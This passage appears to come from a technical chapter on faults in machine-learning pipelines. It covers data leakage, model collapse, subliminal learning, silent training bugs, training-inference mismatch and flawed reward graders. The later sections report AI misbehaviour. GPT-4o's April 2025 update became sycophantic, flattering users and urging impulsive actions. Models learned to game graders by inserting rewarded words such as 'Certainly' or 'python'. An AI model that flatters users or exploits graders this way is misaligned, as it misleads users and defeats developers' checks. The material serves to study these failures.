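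A forecasting model's test results can be misleading if its training set includes data from after the test dates. If an engineer splits two years of daily records at random, the training set will include the days just before and just after most test days. The model can then estimate a test day's figures from the days on either side, but in real use it won't have tomorrow's figures when it forecasts today's.

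Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly, to also include unrepresentative test sets. For example, an autism test set that leaves out borderline cases lacks the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Their definition also includes the pneumonia models that could identify the hospital from the X-ray, so a fault can be both leakage and a shortcut.

### Leakage in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews in which researchers had identified errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and all of them reported leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024.

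These totals do not give the proportion of all machine learning papers with leakage, because they leave out fields without a critical review. Among reviews that report how many papers they examined, the proportion varies widely, with problems in 156 of 171 papers on law but 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging. Most reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

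Kapoor and Narayanan then checked one subject themselves, civil war prediction. Political scientists had begun making these predictions from data such as national income, poverty and type of government. Some reported that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did far better than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. The search returned 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data.

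Four of the 12 papers contained leakage, and only those four claimed an advantage for complex models. One imputed missing values in the training and test data together. Two reused an imputed dataset incorrectly, and the fourth used features that were proxies for the outcome. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other paper, their lead in AUC, the ranking score used for the X-ray models, fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

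Leakage raised the scores of the simple models too, but it raised those of the complex models more, because they can fit more of the accidental patterns that leakage creates. The correction applies only to this subject and does not show that complex models are useless elsewhere. Separately, nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the AUC of 0.85 on that set had a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

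A company can discover leakage by trying a model on a small scale and seeing whether it does worse than it did in testing. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this check does not carry over to science, where the test score is often the finding itself.

### Training on the output of earlier models

Language models now write part of the web, so developers who collect web pages also collect the output of earlier models. Some developers reuse model outputs on purpose, which can bring back unwanted habits, as in OpenAI's "goblin" case. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, named the gradual damage that occurs when each generation of models learns from the one before "model collapse". In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and often has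 much less variety.

Rare topics can disappear when models are trained on other models' output, even if every model reproduces its training data perfectly. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about disposing of hearing-aid batteries. Engineers collect 10,000 documents and train a model on them, then each model writes 10,000 documents to train the next. Apart from chance, each model writes about the topic as often as it appears in its training set. But a set of this size has a 37% chance of containing no document on the topic, and once a set has none, no later model can bring the topic back. The probability that the topic has disappeared rises to 53% by the second set, 73% by the fifth and 84% by the tenth. The average number of documents on the topic stays at one, so in the few cases where the topic survives to the tenth set, it has about six documents on average and is overrepresented. A topic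 that starts with 100 documents is almost certain to survive to the tenth set.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that a process like this always ends with a single repeated item if it runs long enough. Real models also make errors because they cannot represent the data exactly and training does not find the best possible weights. These errors can build up from one generation to the next.

The researchers tested the effect by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuning each later version on the previous version's output. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When later versions were trained without any of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. When a random 10% of the original data was included in each round, the damage was minor. The models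 generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sentences and so probably removed unusual wording faster than ordinary sampling would.

### How much the original data help

Replacing all the old data at every round is an unusual way to build a training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared it with keeping the original data and adding each new model's output. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test loss rose with each generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when new data was added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment is better evidence about repeated training on model output than about human writing.

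Their mathematics explains the difference for simple linear models. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much, because its data are a smaller part of the whole, and

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's bound. A larger dataset alone does not keep the error within this limit. If engineers discard the original data but make each synthetic set bigger than the last, the terms shrink only as 1/i, so their sum keeps growing slowly.

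Keeping the original data did not prevent all the damage. In a test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly as data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Later papers disagree about whether accumulation prevents model collapse. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers argue that it only delays collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes "strong model collapse", in which even a small share of synthetic data keeps the error above a certain level, however much data is added.

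Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, so by its standard a stable model can still have collapsed.

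Researchers agree more about the extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone and that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic but take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss is the main concern for reliability. If a chatbot loses what it learned about hearing-aid batteries, it fails everyone who asks about them, but its average test loss may hardly change.

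### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Model outputs can also carry a trait that no reader would find in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this "subliminal learning" in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They fine-tune a "student" model on these lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student picks cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

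Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and their theory suggests why a shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the geometry. Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared base model, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change that created its preference and ε is the size of that change. If training on the teacher's output moves the student by a small step δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

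‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

For a small enough step, this is negative whenever δ points even partly in the direction of Δ, which it usually does when both models share a base. The teacher's number lists differ from the base model's because of the change Δ, and a student starting from the same weights can reproduce that difference by making some of the same change. The part of Δ that altered the numbers also altered the preference for cats. In a model with different weights, a change that produces similar numbers need not affect the preference for cats.

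Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instruction. A student trained from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in at most 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the standard instruction used in training, the figure was only 12.9%.

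In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on two points. They produced subliminal learning while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, so a shared base is not strictly necessary.

Whether teacher and student come from the same model still makes a large difference when the student learns from number lists. Tang and colleagues counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.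 Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% remained in the OLMo models. A filter that looks for mentions of the trait would miss it in either case.

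In another common form of training, the student writes text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Preferences passed between different models there too, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Part of the explanation is that the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities even where the text never mentioned animals. Leaving those names out of the calculation sharply reduced the effect. The experiments mostly used small models and harmless preferences, so they do not show how readily a more serious fault would spread. But choosing a teacher from another model family gives much less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities than when it learns from number lists.

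## Faults in the training run

Even if the battery plant has corrected its labels, filled the gaps in its photographs and repaired its joins, training on this sound data can produce a faulty classifier, sometimes without any mistake in the code.

### Equal scores, different models

Training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the program reads the examples, so runs with different seeds end with different weights. A pipeline may be underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. Developers usually treat models with equal test scores as interchangeable.

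Even a classifier with two weights can have this problem. Suppose every lithium pack in the plant's training and test photographs is flat and carries a printed mark, and no other battery has either feature. Let x₁ be +1 for a flat battery and −1 otherwise, and let x₂ be +1 for a marked battery and −1 otherwise. The score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a positive score means lithium. Because x₁ equals x₂ in every photograph, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum grows until the classifier labels every photograph correctly, while the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value.

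A flat pack then arrives with its mark worn off. Its score is w₁ − w₂, which equals that starting difference. A classifier that started with w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = −0.01 will label the pack as lithium, and one that started with the two values swapped will send it to the shredder, although both scored 100% on the test set. In the X-ray example, the data favoured the hospital's marker, so every run would tend to learn it. Here the data favour neither feature, so the seed determines how the pack is classified.

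D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated the problem in real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs from ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately distorted images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated photographs and less than half a point apart on ordinary ones.

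D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models, differing only in their random seed, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The models' scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set. A clinic using that type of camera could therefore get one of the better or worse models, and the ordinary test score would not help it tell which.

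Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematical language model three times with different seeds. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 52.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions lie outside the training data, the average was 24.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. This looks like the same pattern, but the evidence is weak. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and the models pick their words partly at random, so even identical models could show a spread of about 3 points.

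Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, which helps engineers track down other faults, but it does not make the model better than models trained with other seeds.

### A wrong average

A silent bug is a programming error that changes results without a crash or an error message. Averages offer an easy way to make one. Developers of language models measure the loss on each token, a word or word fragment. Suppose the disposal chatbot trains on one batch of 100 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0 and another of 900 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0. The correct average over all the tokens is

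(100 × 4.0 + 900 × 2.0) / 1,000 = 2.2.

A program that averages the two means gets 3.0 instead. This gives each token in the short batch a weight of 1/200, five times the correct weight of 1/1,000. Each token in the long batch gets 1/1,800, a little over half the correct weight. The same weights apply to the gradients, so the chatbot fits its short examples more closely than its developers intended. Developers may not notice the error, because 3.0 is a plausible loss and it will still fall during training.

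Several widely used training libraries miscalculated the loss during gradient accumulation, a technique for training with large batches when memory is short. The program splits a batch into parts, computes the gradient for each part, and adds the gradients together before changing the weights. The result should match that of processing the whole batch at once. The libraries averaged the mean losses of the parts, which works only if every part has the same number of tokens.

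According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a developer named Zhaofeng noticed in 2021 that gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than full batches, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered the problem in October 2024. The gap remained when the sums used more precise numbers, so rounding error, a popular explanation, did not account for it. The developers at Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, then removed the division by the number of tokens. The loss curves matched however they split the batch, so the fault had to be in the division. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed the error in its Transformers library, where it had been for "some time", and announced a fix.

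The faulty loss can be lower than the correct one, so developers cannot count on an inflated loss to reveal the bug. If the two mean losses in the chatbot example are swapped, the correct average is 3.8 and the faulty one is still 3.0. Unsloth offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, however long it is.

The same error arises when several processors share a batch, because each one has only its own token count. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), by a member of the Transformers team, explains that an exact fix requires the processors to exchange their counts, which takes time. The bug can also return when developers write their own loss function. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells them to include the token count across all parts, since the library otherwise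 divides by the number of parts.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the developers of this open language model found the bug after models trained with their own program did worse than models trained elsewhere. They traced the gap largely to this error.

### How much two bugs cost

Limozin and colleagues measured the combined effect of the averaging bug and a more serious bug in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many processors. To save memory on their graphics processors (GPUs), developers could move the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, to the computer's main processor. With that option on, only the gradient from the first part of each accumulated batch reached the optimizer. If a batch had eight parts, seven-eighths of its examples had no effect on the weights, although the program still calculated and logged their loss.

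With both bugs present, the mathematics model averaged 48.3% on six benchmarks. Correcting only the averaging bug raised the score to 49.1%, a gain no larger than the variation between seeds. Correcting only the optimizer bug raised it to 53.4%, and correcting both raised it to 54.0%. The optimizer bug therefore accounted for most of the drop in score, while the better-known averaging bug did little harm here.

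The optimizer bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and then distorted research. Several papers proposed mixing example answers and reinforcement learning in one stage of training, and reported better results than the usual method of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. At least some of them had tested the usual method with affected software and their own with unaffected software. After the corrections, the usual method averaged 57.0% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for the best of five published alternatives. Limozin and colleagues note that a mixed stage might still help after a correct round of fine-tuning, which none of those papers had tried.

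### Why a loss curve can look normal

Developers often look for bugs by checking whether the loss falls smoothly, but this check can miss them because gradient descent lowers the loss of the program as written, and the weights can adapt to a wrong calculation. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Megatron-LM, a framework for training a model across many GPUs. When the GPUs shared the table that turns tokens into numbers, the program looked up some wrong entries. The loss took 4,000 training steps, more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct program.

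TTrace compares a program that trains a model across several GPUs with a simpler single-processor version that the developers trust. Both versions start from the same weights and run a single training step on the same data. TTrace records the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the network, reassembles the pieces that different GPUs hold, and compares the values from the two versions.

Two correct programs can give slightly different results because computers round numbers. To estimate how large these differences should be, TTrace runs the trusted version twice, changing the inputs the second time by about the size of a rounding error. A much larger difference between the trusted version and the one being tested indicates a bug. To locate the bug, TTrace gives each part of the network the same fresh input in both versions, so that an error in one part cannot spread to the next.

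In the cases that Jiang and colleagues plotted, bugs caused differences of about 100 times the rounding unit, while ordinary rounding differences stayed close to that unit. TTrace found the bug in the token table in 54 seconds. It detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers had reproduced and three new ones, which NVIDIA, the framework's developer, confirmed. However, the method depends on a sound reference. If the single-processor version also averages the means of unequal batches, the two versions will agree and the test will miss the error. A test of one step can also miss a bug that appears only later in training.

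Many silent bugs occur in code that has no trusted version to compare against. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to adapt old bug reports into tests for similar functions, each with its own standard of correctness. The tests found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, a library that underlies much of machine learning, and 74% of them had been there for more than three years. Comparing an ordinary processor's results with a GPU's, the kind of check that exposed Anthropic's compiler bug, would have missed 96% of them. Some of these bugs may not damage a model, because the researchers' definition also covers slow performance and wrong messages on the screen.

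### Correct libraries, wrong use

A script can also misuse functions that have no bugs themselves. Meijer, Ohl and colleagues (2026) call this a silent semantic fault and study it in scripts that use random forests in *Are We Lost in the Woods?*. For example, a script might number the categories in the training data and in new data separately. If the training data contain "No", "Unknown" and "Yes", numbering them alphabetically starting from 0 makes "Yes" 2. If the new data contain only "No" and "Yes", "Yes" becomes 1, and the model treats every "Yes" as "Unknown".

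One tool reads a script without running it and checks it against rules for 11 kinds of fault. Its developers applied it to notebooks, which combine code and notes, from the data-science site Kaggle. The tool flagged 59% of the 451 notebooks whose data it could also check, mostly for not setting a random seed. Without that category, the share was 18%. In a larger sample of 5,563 notebooks, checked from code alone, the share was 10%.

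These figures depend on what counts as a fault. In the smaller sample, 74 of the 160 faults other than missing seeds were cases where the trees in a forest shared too many training examples, which can lower accuracy but does not always do so. The expert who reviewed a sample of the results did not recognise this as a type of fault. The paper estimates that 91% of the tool's reports are correct, based on a manual check of 37. Kaggle notebooks are often exercises or competition entries, so companies' pipelines may have fewer faults or different ones.

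An earlier classification, *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova and colleagues, 2020), is based on public code, programmers' questions and interviews. It has five main groups of faults: model, inputs, training, GPU use and calls to library functions. The training group includes both wrong loss functions and badly chosen learning rates, so poor settings count as faults alongside programming errors.

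### When generation and training disagree

Reinforcement learning for a language model usually uses two programs. A fast one generates answers, and another calculates how to change the weights. Both load the same weights, so they should give every token the same probability. But they add numbers in different orders, so rounding can give them different results. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

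*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such small differences matter. The researchers built a generator, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compared it with vLLM, a standard generator. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280. Its reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on a separate mathematics test. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the test. The generator was the only difference between the runs, so the mismatch must have caused the collapse.

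The paper's explanation is that training improves the model as the training program calculates it, but some of that improvement does not carry over to the generator. Early in one vLLM run, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved opposite to the intended direction after an update, compared with none when using VeXact.

Standard monitoring can miss the start of the collapse. In an experiment with a smaller model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the usual measures of how far each update moved the model stayed close to normal. Developers who saw only the falling reward might well blame their reward design.

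*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and sound, traces many training collapses to a handful of tokens in an answer, or even a single one. The generator might assign such a token a probability above 0.4 and the training program only 0.01, whereas the two probabilities typically differed by about 0.001 for other tokens. The developers' early remedies delayed the collapse by only a few steps, but strict filtering of the affected data prevented it.

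The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model selects, so the two programs carry out quite different calculations.

The usual correction multiplies each token's gradient by k = p/q, where p is the token's probability in the training program and q its probability in the generator. Yu and colleagues rewrite this ratio as

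k = p + (1 − p)e^ε,

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. The same discrepancy has very different effects on different tokens. If ε = 1, a token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.02, but one with p = 0.10 gets a weight of 2.55. A few tokens with very large ratios can then dominate an update, so the exact correction is right on average but may be too erratic to use.

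Developers therefore cap the ratio or ignore tokens with extreme values. Yu and colleagues set the cap at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so the cap is tighter for tokens the model is more confident about. Of the methods they compared, this one gave the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models. Other teams reduce the mismatch itself by using a more precise number format or making both programs select the same sub-networks. VeXact removes the mismatch completely but is slower.

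### Step sizes, spikes and lost updates

Developers choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. One of the most important is the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. For a model with one weight and the loss L = ½aw², where a measures how steeply the loss curves, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If a = 10 and η = 0.1, the weight reaches its best value, zero, in one step. With η = 0.21, each step multiplies the weight by −1.1 and increases the loss by 21%. With η = 0.001, the weight is still more than a third of its starting value after 100 steps.

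A learning rate that is too low is easy to miss because the loss still falls smoothly while the model learns less than it could, whereas one that is too high is usually obvious at once. Limozin and colleagues copied the fine-tuning settings from one of the papers they examined. These settings had a tenfold lower learning rate, a batch twice as large and a different schedule, and the average score fell from 53.8% to 48.3%.

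A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. One possible cause, based on the one-weight model, is that training moves into a region where the loss curves more steeply, so a learning rate that used to be safe becomes too high. Bad data or a chip that miscalculates can also cause a spike. The loss often recovers, and Xia and colleagues' bit-flip experiments suggest that a spike's height is a poor predictor of lasting damage.

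Very small weight updates can be lost to rounding. To save memory, developers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so if an update adds 0.00001, the result rounds back to the old weight. A thousand such updates should raise the weight by half, but they leave it unchanged.

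*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes fine-tuning runs that lost many small updates because they updated bf16 weights directly. Keeping a more precise copy of the weights during training avoids this problem. In one trial, an overheated processor slowed training to about 74 seconds per step. The team kept the resulting model because the overheating had not changed the calculations.

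### Where a bug ends and a bad choice begins

The runs with two bugs and the run with poor settings both averaged 48.3% on the same six benchmarks, so Limozin and colleagues could not have identified their problem from the score. When the battery counter returns to zero, everyone agrees that this is a fault. Training seldom has such a clear standard, because nobody knows beforehand what score the correct program would reach. A disappointing result may come from a bug, a poor setting or a hard task.

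Reading the code does not always show whether a training run is faulty. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that works properly only if all its inputs have roughly the same scale. The same five-line training script may be right for one dataset and wrong for another, and the library's official documentation did not mention the scaling requirement.

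Unequal weighting of tokens can be deliberate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes fine-tuning that weights every token equally in the first stage and every conversation equally in the second. In the second stage, a token in a short reply therefore counts more than one in a long reply. NVIDIA chose this to keep long outputs from dominating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents the two weightings as alternatives with different trade-offs. But developers may choose one without knowing it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that sets the weighting, one of which drifts towards shorter answers.

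NVIDIA's choice to count every conversation equally makes a token's weight depend on the length of its own conversation, whereas the gradient-accumulation error makes it depend on which other texts happen to be in the same part of the batch, and so on how much memory the computer has. No developer would want the weight to depend on memory. Developers can test for such errors, even without knowing the right answer, by changing something that should make no difference, such as the number of processors, and checking whether the result changes. This test would not expose a poor learning rate, which gives the same poor result on any number of processors.

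A wrong answer from a waste-disposal chatbot affects a householder the same way whether a bug or a poor choice of training settings caused it. The distinction matters more for repair, because fixing a bug in a shared library helps everyone who uses it, while developers have to reconsider a learning rate for each model and dataset.

When there is no standard to check a program against, it can be compared with separately written software. With both bugs corrected, the program that Limozin and colleagues repaired scored 54.0%, and verl, an independent program, scored 53.8%, which suggests that neither has another large error. But early versions of verl and two other popular programs also had the averaging bug, so comparing any of these with each other would not have revealed it.

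## Faults in reward signals and graders

A bug-free training program will still produce a bad model if the score it maximises is wrong. In reinforcement learning, graders produce that score, and chatbot developers usually combine several because no single grader covers everything they want. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

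### Adding up rewards

The simplest way to combine reward signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ,

where rₖ is an answer's score on signal k and wₖ is the weight of that signal. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, then compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

with both statistics taken over that group of answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

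Suppose the disposal chatbot's main signal scores accuracy, and a householder asks whether a swollen phone battery can go in the kitchen bin. The correct answer, no, scores 0.30 higher on this signal than a more convenient wrong answer. The developers consider adding three more signals with the same weight, for householders' ratings, friendliness and brevity, and each scores the convenient answer 0.12 higher. Adding any one of them leaves the correct answer ahead by 0.18, so developers who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Adding any two leaves it ahead by 0.06, but adding all three puts it behind by 0.06, and training then pushes the chatbot towards the wrong answer.

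A new signal can also weaken an old one without opposing it. If the new scores are uncorrelated with accuracy but vary as much as the accuracy scores from answer to answer, the standard deviation of R grows by a factor of √2, and accuracy's contribution to the advantage falls to 71% of its former size. If the new scores vary three times as much, it falls to 32%. A signal's influence therefore depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight.

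### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish the weights, and it described the ratings as one likely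 contributor among several.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI looked at the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users who tried the new version. But the A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well on both.

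OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of its expert testers named sycophancy, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI still had the old weights, this was faster than correcting the reward and training again would have been.

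### When a pass/fail grader makes random mistakes

Many tasks use a simpler reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let r be the share of the model's answers that are correct, f the grader's false-positive rate (the chance that it passes a wrong answer) and g its false-negative rate (the chance that it fails a correct one). The expected reward is

r(1 − g) + (1 − r)f = f + (1 − f − g)r.

With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7r. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.52, and one that is right 80% of the time earns 0.66. The better model still earns more, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14. Random label noise shrinks gaps between test scores in the same way. If f + g = 1, all models earn the same average reward, and if f + g is greater than 1, worse models earn more.

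GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant f and leaves the multiplier J = 1 − f − g. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for training. In their simplified model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, so a noisy grader delays learning without changing where it ends. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted grades, and it improved, stalled or declined as the sign of J predicted.

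The prediction that noise only delays learning is less well supported. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with corrupted grades. Generating many more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap caused by the noise.

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), shows how much tolerance for wrong grades varies. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with flipped grades on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also point out that Rad and colleagues' theory predicts full recovery only when training has no penalty for moving far from the starting model. Many developers use such a penalty, which can make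 training settle at a lower accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about which errors do more harm. With J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models scored 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% for clean training. In the school mathematics experiment, however, false negatives did damage faster. The σ term in the equation may explain the difference. For a model that is right 10% of the time, J/σ is 1.0 if all errors are false positives (f = 0.5, g = 0), but 2.3 if all are false negatives (f = 0, g = 0.5). For a model that is right 90% of the time, the two values are reversed. False positives should therefore slow learning more while most answers are wrong, as most were in the Python experiment, and false negatives should slow it more once most answers are right.

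Real graders often have a J (the share of correct answers passed minus the share of wrong answers passed) well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that on the mathematics test MATH-500, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model grader failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

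Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". Four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. *TinyV* (2025) found that such false negatives were widespread in one large mathematics dataset and slowed training. Tests of computer programs more often make the opposite error and accept incorrect code. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

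### When the mistakes depend on style

The formula treats f and g as constants, but training can change them. If a grader passes any answer that contains a certain word, the model can raise f by using the word more often. Once every answer contains it, f is 1, g is 0 and J is 0, so a grader that was mostly right at the start of training gives no information about which answers are correct.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared this kind of error with random ones. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always determine the right answer, and added one kind of error at a time to the grader. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of such questions correctly. Afterwards, on 500 new questions, they scored as follows:

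| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
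| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

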